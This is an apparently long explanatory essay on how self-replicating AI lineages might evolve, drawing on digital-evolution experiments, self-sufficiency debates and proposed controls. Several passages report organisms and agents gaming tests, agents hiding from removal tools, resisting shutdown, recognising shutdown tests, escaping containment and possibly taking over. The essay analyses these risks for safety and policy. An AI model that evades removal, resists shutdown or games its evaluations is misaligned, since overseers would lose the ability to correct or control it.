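Training the ancestor took 15.6 units, so it produced 24 offspring, of which only one or two would be exact copies. After 16 generations of selection, the rate of exact copying had reached 92 per cent, mainly because of two mutations. One made the model slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster. A model with both mutations produced 25 offspring, about as many as the ancestor, but 21 of them were exact copies.

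In an earlier attempt, Hintze selected organisms for how fast they trained, without checking whether their offspring worked. A mutant that barely trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17, but none of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in generation 18. This is another case of organisms evolving to pass a test without doing what it was meant to reward. It also fits the mathematical result that a lineage's prospects can be much worse than its first members' success suggests.

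Hintze followed three single lines of descent for longer, to see what happens to parts of a genome that selection does not act on. One genome carried a short story in its comments. After 300 steps, the story had lost its title and 40 per cent of its length. Another carried 100 facts that the first model could recall when asked, and after 300 steps its descendant could answer only 84 of the questions. The third carried instructions for a simple game of catching falling blocks. In this line, selection did act on the game score, and the line reached perfect play at step 107.

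An AI lineage's rules about how to treat people might decay like the short story. This would tend to happen if copying was imperfect and the rules had no effect on which copies spread, even without any pressure towards cruelty. Exact copying would prevent this, and computers are good at exact copying.

### When selection stops evolution

Exact copying has a cost for the lineage, as Hintze found when he made the weights themselves the genome. The organisms now recited a program that copied their 10,761 weights and altered each one with a small probability *p*. The chance that a child was identical to its parent was

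(1 − *p*)^10,761

This is about 34 per cent when *p* is one in 10,000, the highest rate Hintze tried, and about 97 per cent at the lowest rate, three in a million. He ran 100 populations at each of four rates for up to 5,000 generations, scoring them on the block-catching game. No population came close to perfect play. The average score of the working organisms rose from 50 per cent to between 57 and 60 and then stalled. At the highest rate, most populations accumulated so many harmful mutations that they died out.

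Twelve populations at that rate survived by evolving a way to turn off mutation instead. They all evolved the same two-character change to the line of code that altered the weights, which turned the rest of the line into a comment. From then on they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. An organism with this change had an immediate advantage, because none of its children carried a new harmful mutation. When Hintze ran 80 more populations in which perfect copies could not reproduce, all died out.

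These frozen organisms resemble the locked copies in Harris's model, where a shrinking minority keeps searching for better designs. In a population of 100, that minority can disappear, as it did in Hintze's populations, which became locked into mediocre designs.

This counts against a simple version of the evolutionary scenario, in which AI systems that copy themselves must keep adapting. Selection among them may favour faithful copying so strongly that adaptation stops. Adaptation would continue if the environment kept changing and lineages with some variation kept winning, or if variation came from deliberate redesign rather than random damage to the weights. Hintze suggests, but did not test, that it might also continue if a model copied its weights and then trained the copy further on inherited material that varies.

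Hintze tested whether an ordinary language model could reproduce by teaching. The parent was Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest models in general use, with 600 million weights. It generated two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and a new network learned from them. The child repeated the genome well, but on standard tests its advantage over random guessing was only about a third of its parent's. Producing it took about two days on a powerful rented processor. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one consumer graphics card. Larger models could write the genome of a tiny replicator, as five of nine leading models did when he asked, but the resulting organisms were nothing like the models themselves.

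### From small programs to capable AI

Müller and colleagues draw on digital evolution to argue that replicators free of human control "reliably" start to cheat, live as parasites, deceive and manipulate, however simple they are. Tierra is good evidence for cheating and parasitism, and Ofria's programs are evidence for deception, in the sense that misleading a test helped them reproduce. The word "reliably" is harder to defend, because the outcome depended on what the environment allowed. Parasites could arise in Tierra because programs could run their neighbours' code, but they could not arise that way in Hintze's sandbox, which kept each organism out of the others' files. AI agents that share notes, tools and messages live in conditions more like Tierra's, though the people who set up those conditions can change them.

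Boudry claims that it would take thousands of generations of blind selection to produce a desire for dominance or self-preservation. Tierra's first parasite arose from a change to one instruction. This does not refute him, because a parasite of 45 instructions has no desires. But a lineage can start exploiting others long before it has anything like a drive, and it harms its hosts just as much as if it had one.

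There is little evidence about how capable systems would evolve under long, uncontrolled selection, which is where evidence would be most useful. The long runs without human-chosen goals used programs that could do nothing except copy themselves. The experiments with capable language models lasted only a few rounds or a few dozen versions, and a benchmark, a game or a budget set by people decided the winners. Any prediction has to combine these two kinds of results, and capability could either speed evolution up or slow it down. A capable agent might find in one generation a trick that random mutation would take thousands of generations to reach, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's short route to a perfect score suggests. But it might also be so expensive to run that there would be few generations, with people watching each one.

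An experiment on this would need a closed network, agents that could rewrite their own instructions, a fixed supply of computing power and no score. It would also take a long time. The SWE-bench run of the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks to produce 80 agents, two at a time, or a little over eight hours for each. At that speed, a single line of descent would take nearly a year to reach a thousand generations.

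## What would digital intelligences need to reproduce without people?

Hintze's language models wrote the texts that their offspring were produced from, but they ran on processors that people had made, powered and paid for. So has every other experiment in digital evolution so far. Digital minds would have to take over a lot of work from people before they could do without them, which Hinton fears may happen.

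In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defined an AI population as completely self-sufficient if the AIs could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition covers the chips, mines, power stations and robots as well as the AIs. Whether a population meets it also depends on what people have handed over. An AI that could run the electricity grid would fail Cotra's test if people were still running the grid when they died and the AI had no robots to take their place.

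### Von Neumann's machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what a machine would need to build another machine like itself. He imagined it floating in a large container with an almost unlimited supply of simple parts. His design, as described in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), has a constructor *A*, which can build any machine from a coded description; a copier *B*, which duplicates descriptions; a controller *C*; and a tape. The tape holds φ(*A* + *B* + *C*), the coded description of the constructor, copier and controller combined.

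The controller first has the constructor follow the tape and build a second *A* + *B* + *C*. Then it has the copier duplicate the tape, puts the duplicate into the new machine and starts it. The constructor treats the tape as instructions, while the copier reproduces it without interpreting it. Because the copier duplicates the tape, the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would lead to an endless regress. If the tape also describes some extra device, the offspring will have the device too, and a copying error in that part of the tape becomes a heritable mutation. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

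Von Neumann also thought there was a critical level of complexity below which machines can build only machines simpler than themselves. A car factory, for example, makes cars, which are simpler than the factory and can't build one. Above that level, machines can build others as complex as themselves or more so.

For an AI system, the weights and code are the tape, and any computer is an excellent copier. The constructor is everything that turns ore, sand and fuel into a working computer, and people currently do much of that work. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that copying a computer file seems like self-reproduction only because the operating system that does the copying is already there.

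A virus has no constructor of its own, so it uses the cell's. AI systems could likewise multiply for a long time on machines people had made. But their numbers could never exceed what those machines could run, and the machines wear out.

### Copying, computing power and money

Copying the weights is the easiest step. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. Software already copies weights whenever a company adds servers, and people only have to give permission.

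Evaluations have found that models can copy themselves in test settings. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that success rates on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to late 2025, notes that the settings were simplified and that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

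A successful copy may still add nothing to a population. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, count a system as a member only if it is running and can help to add further members. By that definition, a copy of the weights on an idle disk does not count. Members also drop out when they use up their budgets, lose access to a computer or get shut down, so a population grows only if additions exceed losses. If each member adds *a* new ones a month on average and a fraction *l* of members disappear, the population after *t* months is

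*N*(*t*) = *N*(0) × (1 + *a* − *l*)^*t*

With *a* = 0.2 and *l* = 0.3, a population of 1,000 makes more than 1,400 successful copies in a year but still shrinks to about 280. A test showing that a model can copy itself once gives some information about *a* but none about *l*.

Agents already routinely start other agents. Crawley and Tanaka note that developers train some recent models to delegate work to subagents, and that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on one mathematical problem. People still own the machines and set the budgets. An agent with standing authority to rent computers would no longer need approval for each new instance, although somebody could withdraw that authority.

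People are also rapidly increasing the computing power available to compete for. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. The number of agents the world can run has probably risen faster than total computing capacity, because newer chips and systems are better suited to running agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity as a whole.

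To reproduce without people, a digital intelligence would need money for computing. An agent on a server that rents for $20 an hour would have to earn about $175,000 a year to support itself, and twice that to support a second copy as well. Many AI systems may bring in that much, but the money belongs to the companies that run them. When agents have run businesses themselves, the results have been poor. Cotra observed in January that Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, could not yet manage a profitable vending machine. In August, Binder wrote in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that watching Claude run a small shop was still a bit like watching a child with a lemonade stand.

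An agent would also need a person or company to hold the bank account and sign the lease, because software ordinarily can't legally own anything. A company whose owner never looked at the accounts would be enough, as would a human partner who took a share of the profits.

A copy that never changed would have increasing difficulty covering its costs. Binder notes that the cost of a given level of AI ability falls quickly from year to year, so newer systems would keep undercutting an old one. Cheaper chips would reduce the old system's costs, but it would not benefit from its rivals' better designs. Even if it could run indefinitely, it could go bankrupt within a few years unless it had better successors.

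### Designing a successor

AI systems already do much of this work. According to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Epoch AI finds that the use of coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, though the improvement in the resulting models could be much smaller. People still choose the goals, decide which large training runs to pay for and judge whether the result is good enough to release.

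Zhang, Yuan and Zhang think current systems lack something more basic, a description of themselves good enough to work out what a change would do. They hypothesize that self-improvement has a threshold like von Neumann's, which a system can cross only with such a description. They point out that systems that revise their own answers without outside feedback usually stop improving after a few rounds and sometimes get worse. Models trained on the output of earlier models, generation after generation, also lose variety. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang say nobody has a single measure of a language model's complexity, so the threshold can't yet be located.

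Digital intelligences do depend on outside feedback, but it doesn't have to come from people. An AI that designed a successor to operate a mine could judge it by how many tonnes of ore it produced. Feedback from people would be harder to replace for tasks meant to please them, but a population that no longer dealt with people would have no reason to do those tasks.

Reproduction also doesn't require a new design. Most bacteria leave offspring almost identical to themselves and do very well. AI systems would need better successors mainly if they had to keep up with rivals or if their surroundings changed.

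### Chips

The United States had 5,427 data centres in 2025, more than ten times as many as any other country, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made nearly all the most advanced AI chips (Taipei Times, 2026). *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) reports that TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips of all kinds. Its lead is smaller when older types of chip are included. *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (TrendForce, 2026) reports that TSMC earned 72.5 per cent of the revenue from making chips for other companies in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung, in second place, earned 5.9 per cent. Customers had booked all of TSMC's capacity for the two generations of chip most in demand for AI.

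The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes an American plan to meet 40 per cent of the country's demand for advanced chips from domestic factories by the end of President Trump's term. If the plan succeeds, the supply would be less fragile, but the new factories would also need trained people. The chipmaker TSMC depends on many suppliers. Globaia, which maps the physical supply chain behind AI, lists 109 stages and counts 32 as chokepoints, where one company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

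Existing chips would keep a population going for a while. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, half would still be working after six and a half years. Cotra adds that AIs could fit more copies on the same hardware by making themselves smaller or more efficient, until they ran out of improvements. After that, growth would require new chips.

Much of the knowledge needed to make chips is not written down. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs.

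Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on exactly this knowledge, and that a sufficiently capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Lee doubts that replacing the staff would be so profitable, since it would not necessarily make a factory run faster. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories. TSMC's full order book supports her insofar as it shows unmet demand, but it doesn't show that a shortage of workers limits production. Lee also suspects that the expertise is the hardest thing to move to America.

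### Electricity

For several months in 2026, the largest AI data centre was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. By November, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle had passed it, at about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). These figures cover the computing hardware but not the cooling. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

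A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so the power for Colossus 2 could run about 47 million brains, and the power for New Carlisle about 52 million. Hinton's argument that biological intelligence had to come first rests on this difference in energy use, since no animal could have obtained a gigawatt by foraging.

However, the comparison overstates how much power a single digital mind needs, because a data centre runs many copies at once. If a server that draws 10 kilowatts handles a hundred conversations, each one uses 100 watts, five times as much as a human brain. The power figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI expects its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about four times out of five, and a site doesn't always draw as much power as it could. Digital intelligences would still need a steady supply of power, and the sites are growing. Microsoft's Wisconsin site should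 reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

Software can balance an electricity grid, but people still repair the lines, deliver the fuel and replace the transformers. Solar panels and batteries would reduce this work, since a solar farm needs no fuel and few staff. A solar farm would also outlast a coal-fired power station if everyone disappeared. But panels and batteries eventually fail, and replacing them requires factories.

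### Bodies that can be repaired

The remaining requirement is physical labour. Cotra thinks today's humanoid robots aren't useful mainly because of their brains, which AI is improving quickly, while Lee thinks their bodies are inadequate too. A robot can dance, but picking something up without crushing it takes delicate control of force, and a human hand is full of touch sensors.

Binder's evidence favours Cotra. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. People who have lost a hand can farm and weld with a prosthesis that has two rigid hooks and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work with such a crude device, good control matters more than good hands. Lee partly accepts this, saying that cheap,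 reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs, though people might first have to fit the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Reliability is a better reason for doubt, and Binder's examples don't address it. A human body can work for decades and heals when it is cut. Lee contrasts it with a prototype robot that needs repairs after a few days. If a robot can work for a week for each day that another robot spends repairing it, one mechanic can maintain seven workers. If the repairs take a week, every worker needs its own mechanic, and so does every mechanic, so repairs take up all the robots' labor.

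Robot production would also have to grow enormously. Production of all kinds of robots doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI. It estimates that a shortage of high-precision reducers, the compact gearboxes in robots' joints, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, about thirty times what factories make now. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise.

Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Making 17 million humanoid robots a year would require a thousandfold increase in present output, or about ten doublings. That would take ten years if output doubled every year and thirty if it doubled every three years. The two debaters' forecasts also differ by decades. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population is possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance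 within twenty years. His median forecast is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Six years ago, Lee wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. The robots worked well and the company that made them has grown, but they are still not everywhere. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job with specialised machines and hire a person for the rest. Those people would be hard to replace because they would be scattered, with one at a mine in Chile, for example, and another connecting fibre-optic cables in a crawl space.

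Digital intelligences may not need robots at all. Cotra suggests that very capable AIs could direct laboratory work on tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks it could take decades.

### How fast could industry build more of itself?

Binder, who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from the point where AI can do any work a person can, at a competitive cost. He then asks how fast an economy that manufactured its own workers could grow. A simplified version of his calculation treats all machinery as one good:

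growth rate = (yearly output − materials and wear − consumption) / value of machinery

Suppose machinery worth $100 makes $120 of goods a year, of which $50 goes on materials and replacing worn-out parts. If the other $70 becomes new machinery as soon as it is made, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 70 per cent a year and doubles in about a year. If people consume $60 of the $70, doubling takes about seven years.

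A real economy makes thousands of goods, and a shortage of one can hold up the rest. Von Neumann found a way to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow, with every input growing in step. Binder applied it to the US government's tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and replaced workers with robots and computer chips. In his model, output doubled roughly every year. The doubling time was longer when he allowed for the time it takes to build factories, but still well under two years. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive had little effect, because they were a small part of the total. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months.

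Growth would be slower at first, because factories would have few robots and few of the machine tools needed to make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again.

He answers several objections. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output, so even a large rise in the cost of minerals would not slow growth much. Cheap oil would run out, but an economy based on solar and nuclear power could still double in about two years. If one task in twenty still needed people, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This last answer assumes that the released workers can do the remaining task and live near it, which Lee doubts. At one doubling a year, the economy would also reach the twentyfold limit in a little over four years.

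Binder supports the method by citing its inventor, Wassily Leontief, who in 1945 predicted America's steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But the economy still worked in much the same way in 1950, so his success is weaker evidence that the method would work for an economy in which nearly every factory is new and has no human workers. The calculation also assumes that AI can do all the work, so it cannot settle the dispute between Cotra and Lee. If Cotra is right, though, the calculation implies that self-sufficient AI would not stay small for long.

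Binder discussed these results on the podcast of Forethought, a research organisation where, in 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar had described an "industrial explosion". In their account, it begins with AI directing people, who still do the manual work. Lee thinks it plausible that AI could direct human workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can replace them, though he hopes the workers would refuse.

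Computing capacity is already growing faster than Binder's automated economy would, because AI companies are drawing chips, electricity and builders from the much larger economy around them. A population that had to supply itself could not sustain that pace. Once it had taken over the available machines, it could grow only as fast as its own industry, apart from any gains in efficiency.

### Who depends on whom?

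For now, people allocate the chips and the power, so they determine the fitness of every AI lineage. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI, according to Epoch AI. If those rates continued for three years, the ratio of Anthropic's spending to OpenAI's would grow about 2.4-fold. Some of the money pays for research and training, so spending is only a rough guide to how many copies of a model are running. The difference in growth depends on customers and investors, who could change their minds.

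The supply chain is long, so people can intervene at many points. They can refuse an order for chips or disconnect a data centre long before they have to deal with a robot. As long as any essential stage needs people, a population of AIs that lost all human cooperation would eventually die out.

But withholding cooperation becomes more expensive as people come to rely on AI. A country where AI produces 1 per cent of output could switch it all off for a month and lose less than 0.1 per cent of a year's output. If AI produced 60 per cent, the loss would be 5 per cent, even if hospitals and food deliveries carried on as normal. People could decide against a shutdown even if no AI resisted. Similarly, farmers completely control the reproduction of maize, because it cannot spread its own seeds, but many countries could not afford to stop planting it.

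Rivalry between countries adds to the pressure. In Binder's doubling economy, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much, including weapons, so a government that paused its machines would worry about one that hadn't. Cotra describes a later stage in which every country relies wholly on an automated military and it would be trivial for AI systems to take over if they wanted to.

Governments might also come to depend less on their citizens. Binder argues that rulers have had to listen to people partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers who live on oil revenue can often ignore their people, and he fears that full automation could let every state do the same. Only a small group of people would then control the chips and electricity, and they could select for very different traits from those the public would choose.

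Cotra expects a period when people still do odd tasks and nobody is sure how replaceable they are, or whether AI has become self-sufficient. She would like someone to map the whole chain and track how many people it still needs. The difference between a million and a thousand matters a great deal to her, because an AI that needed only a thousand might find enough people who were willing to help or could be coerced.

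## What would follow if people lost control of selection, and how could they keep it?

AI systems that multiplied without human approval would compete with people for electricity, computing power, and the land and materials needed to supply them. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, Müller and colleagues argue that a system that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. The system would not have to be hostile or more intelligent than people. The rabies virus has only five genes, yet it can make infected animals bite others, which spreads the virus.

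Growth alone can cause harm when resources are limited. A population of AI systems that used 1 per cent of a fixed electricity supply and doubled every year would need all of it in less than seven years. The Brighter Side of News reports that the April paper gives cyanobacteria as an example of an unintended catastrophe. These microbes gave off oxygen as waste, which built up in the air more than two billion years ago and probably poisoned much of the life on Earth.

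An escaped population could not start on that scale, because it would have to run on other people's computers until it could operate its own mines and chip factories. It could still do great damage. According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. That is less than 1 per cent of the world's yearly output, so it would be a disaster but nowhere near extinction. To do much worse, the agents would need to become self-sufficient or get human help.

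People might give that help willingly. Estep (2026) argues in *Instrumental succession* that today's models have no lasting goal that would lead them to seek power, but that their owners seek it for them. Companies protect their models from interference, improve them, and buy them chips and energy. As they do so, they hand over more and more decisions, until the AI may be in charge without having tried to be. Estep doubts that natural selection explains this, because AI lacks the large populations and regular generations of living things. But the two accounts are quite compatible, because if companies that hand over more decisions grow faster, their models get more computing power and so spread.

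### Minds that lose what people value

Competition could also destroy much of what people care about even as intelligence flourished. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues this in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which questions the assumption that evolution tends towards better forms of life. He describes two ways evolution could go wrong among minds that run on computers, including emulations of human brains.

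In one scenario Bostrom imagines, minds become more productive by outsourcing. An emulation stops doing its own arithmetic and buys a standard module that does it better. Then it replaces its memory for faces, its command of language and its planning. Each replacement pays for itself, but eventually only a collection of modules working together is left. If consciousness depended on how the original mind joined these functions together, the collection might not be conscious. Society could then be enormously complex and intelligent but contain nobody whose welfare matters.

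In the other, minds survive but stop doing anything except work. People spend a lot of time on music, jokes, dancing and sport. One theory is that these activities evolved partly as advertisements, since only a healthy and clever person can do them well. Digital minds might be able to prove their abilities more directly, for example by letting an inspector test them, which would make the advertisements a waste of computing power. Suppose 99 per cent of minds spend a tenth of their resources on these activities and the rest spend nothing. If the playful minds leave nine successors for every ten that the others leave, they lose their majority after 44 generations.

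Bostrom was exploring possibilities, not making a forecast. Nobody knows whether consciousness is dispensable, and some kinds of play may help minds work well. Curiosity, for example, leads to discoveries. The argument requires only that a valued trait use more resources than it brings in. It is also a reply to Moravec's optimism about machines as humanity's children. Even if people could be proud of their first digital descendants, competition among those descendants might remove the traits that had made people proud.

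### Does imperfect containment make things worse?

If AI systems escaped, people would try to remove them. Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control will select most strongly for ways of evading it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

Suppose a million agents are running on hijacked computers, and 100 of them have a trait that helps them hide. Defenders use a tool that removes 99.9 per cent of ordinary agents but only half of those that hide. About 1,000 ordinary agents and 50 hidden ones survive. Suppose both kinds then multiply equally fast until there are a million agents again, and the defenders use the same tool. This time about 950 ordinary agents and 23,800 hidden ones survive. Over the two rounds, hidden agents have gone from 0.01 per cent of the population to 96 per cent.

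Doctors face the same problem with tuberculosis and HIV, and deal with it by giving several drugs at once. If one agent in 10,000 can survive the first of two tools, one in 10,000 can survive the second, and the two abilities are unrelated, only one in 100 million can survive both. A population of a million would probably contain none. But this holds only if resistance arises by chance. An agent that could read about both tools and rewrite its own code might find a way round both at once.

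The warning also makes containment seem more hopeless than it is. The smallpox vaccine did not reach everyone, but health workers still eradicated the disease by vaccinating people around each outbreak. A population dies out if its members leave fewer than one successor each on average. If *N* agents leave an average of *R* successors, and *R* is less than 1, the total number of new agents before the population dies out is

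new agents = *N* × *R* / (1 − *R*)

At *R* = 0.9, 100 agents will produce about 900 more. If each new agent has a one in 10,000 chance of being a variant that the defenders can't remove, the chance that at least one appears is about 9 per cent. Stronger control that reduces *R* to 0.5 allows only 100 more agents and cuts the chance to 1 per cent. But if defenders wait until there are 100,000 agents, they should expect about ten resistant variants even at *R* = 0.5. Imperfect control can therefore succeed if it is strong and starts early. The most dangerous policy is to keep removing some of the population and letting the rest grow back.

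### Malware, parasites and mammoths

Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics. He even thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through accident or deliberate release, and will be very hard to remove completely. He expects a long arms race rather than the end of the world.

His main evidence is computer viruses, the closest thing so far to feral AI. Some of them change their own code to avoid detection. A new virus may spread quickly at first, but defenders have always caught up long before it infected every computer. One of the worst, NotPetya, which Russian military hackers released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by the American government's estimate, and the world recovered. This history suggests that defenders can learn, but it is less reassuring about the speed of future attackers, because nearly every improvement in malware has come from a person,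 who needs time to think and usually wants the victims' computers to keep working. An agent that could find new weaknesses by itself would not have to wait for a person. Defenders can also use AI, so the outcome would depend on which side could act on a discovery faster.

Boudry also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill all their prey. In his later essay he adds that viruses often become less lethal. The usual explanation is that a parasite loses its means of survival as its hosts become scarce. But people would want more from a future with AI than the survival of their species, and a host species can survive a parasite that kills most of the individuals it infects. Australia released the myxoma virus against its rabbits in 1950, and they survived as a species even though the virus killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Milder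 strains took over within a few years, but most of these still killed at least 70 per cent.

The explanation also fails for parasites that don't depend on any particular host. A fungus that infects hundreds of amphibian species has wiped out about 90 of them in the past half-century, because it can lose one host and live on the others. People would have some protection as long as feral AI needed them to keep the power on and make chips. An AI population that ran its own industry would no longer depend on people, and it could grow while the human population fell.

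In a footnote, Boudry raises the exception that humans drove several species of large animal to extinction towards the end of the last ice age. He answers that this was a contest between a uniquely intelligent species with tools and some large, dumb animals, whereas feral AI would have to compete with benign, domesticated AI.

The exception matters because superior intelligence and technology are what people fear in AI. Hunters could have wiped out mammoths without meaning to. If a population of 10,000 mammoths could grow by 3 per cent a year and hunters killed 5 per cent a year, it would shrink by 2 per cent a year and disappear in less than 500 years. Boudry says feral AI could threaten human existence only if it improved itself so fast that nobody had time to respond. The mammoths died out slowly, but unlike people, they could not notice the trend and organise against it.

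His answer therefore depends on the domesticated AI. It would start with a large advantage, because companies own nearly all the best chips and can search their own machines, while escaped systems would have to hide. But to hunt those systems, it would need permission to enter and shut down many computers, which would make it a valuable target for them. It would also have to stay loyal, and the July incident gives some reason to doubt that it would.

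One of Boudry's readers offers a further reason for hope. Unlike wolves, feral dogs descend from animals that people bred, and they are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. An escaped AI would likewise start with the traits its developers had given it. Selection would determine how long those traits lasted, since an escaped system that accepted shutdown would soon lose out to one that didn't.

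### Controlling copies and their inheritance

People could act on variation, heredity or reproduction, Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. They could also let selection continue but change which traits succeed.

Müller and colleagues concentrate on keeping reproduction under centralised human control, which they say must be "absolute and complete". They would also treat fine-tuned models, merged models and adapters as genetic material, as Rana and Singh report. Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and refuse some orders. A website that hosts AI models could check uploads in a similar way.

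Checking AI would be harder, however. A DNA company can often recognise the gene for a known toxin, but nobody can reliably tell what an adapter will do by looking at its 65,000 numbers. The website would have to test each adapter or compare it with a list of forbidden files, and changing a single number would get an adapter past a simple comparison. Absolute control is also impossible for open models that people have already downloaded. It might still be possible for the largest new models, which need computing power that only a few companies have.

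The group's narrower proposal, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, has wider support, including from Boudry. It would restrict only uncontrolled copying, not variation or inheritance. Criminals would ignore the ban, and a careless company might break it by accident. Lawmakers would also have to define self-replication. Companies already sell agents that start other agents to help with a task. A definition that covered these would ban a popular product, but one that exempted them might miss an agent that kept its helpers running.

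Rana and Singh want regulators to know when such controls are needed. They say existing rules are based on how capable a system is and what its makers intend, so regulators can miss the point at which a single system turns into an evolving population. Their "evolvability risk assessment" would test whether the system can become a lineage, using the five properties described earlier. To show the urgency, they cite Continual Harness, a recent project in which an agent improved its own instructions, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run.

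An assessment affects evolution only if somebody acts on it. Rana and Singh would therefore require developers to keep certain records and would allow a release only if the system stayed within fixed limits.

| Requirement | What it would control | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may not obtain cloud computers by themselves | Reproduction | A human partner rents the computers |
| Agents may not deploy themselves unsupervised | Reproduction | Supervisors approve requests out of habit |
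| Each variant carries a digital signature that its issuer can cancel | Reproduction of unapproved variants | Some machines run unsigned software |
| Developers record the ancestry of instructions, memories, adapters and merges | Inheritance that nobody has noticed | Only law-abiding developers keep records |
| Agents run in closed environments, with independent logs of risky actions | Escape and concealment | An agent finds a gap in the environment |
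| Agents pass shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions | The spread of variants that resist shutdown | A variant recognises the test |

The records of ancestry may be the most useful of these requirements. If a model had a hidden flaw, its developer could use them to find every system that had inherited it. At present, an adapter can change hands several times and end up in a product whose maker doesn't know where the adapter came from.

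### Changing what selection rewards

Hendrycks recommends carefully designing AI systems' motives, constraining what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

Designers can shape the motives that a lineage starts with, but those motives could decay over the generations, as the short story did in Hintze's experiment. If 1 per cent of successors lost a kind motive in each generation, only 37 per cent would still have it after 100 generations, even if it put them at no disadvantage. If the motive also made a system less profitable, it would disappear faster.

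Constraints limit an agent's behaviour, for example by stopping it from spending money without permission. They help even if the agent's motives are bad. But firms gain by loosening them, as in Hendrycks's story about competing companies.

Institutions are left with the hardest job, which is to make good conduct an advantage. Liability laws can make a fraudulent agent too expensive to run, and large customers can refuse to buy systems that fail an outside inspection. The objective tests that Harris proposes are another way to do this. Hendrycks also considers using groups of AI systems to restrain any that try to take over. These institutions have to judge conduct accurately, because rewarding apparent honesty selects for systems that appear honest, whether or not they are. AI systems used as police might also start cooperating with the systems they were meant to restrain.

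Amodei thinks competition itself can help people keep control of selection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is selection for safety through the labour market. It probably works best for practices that job candidates can see and that cost little. The evidence is his own experience as an employer.

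### One authority for everyone

Bostrom argued that in some circumstances only global coordination would be enough, because if a single country or company let its digital minds compete without limits, they could outgrow all the others. He called the alternative a singleton, a single decision-making authority at the highest level with no rival strong enough to threaten it. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everyone shared and that included ways of protecting itself.

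A singleton could let evolution continue but change the fitness of different kinds of mind by taxing some activities and subsidising others. In the earlier example, the playful minds grow only 90 per cent as fast as the minds that only work. A tax that took 10 per cent of the workers' growth would remove the difference, and a slightly higher one would favour play. Hendrycks's institutions work in a similar way, but nobody could escape a singleton's rules by moving, as a company can escape a national law.

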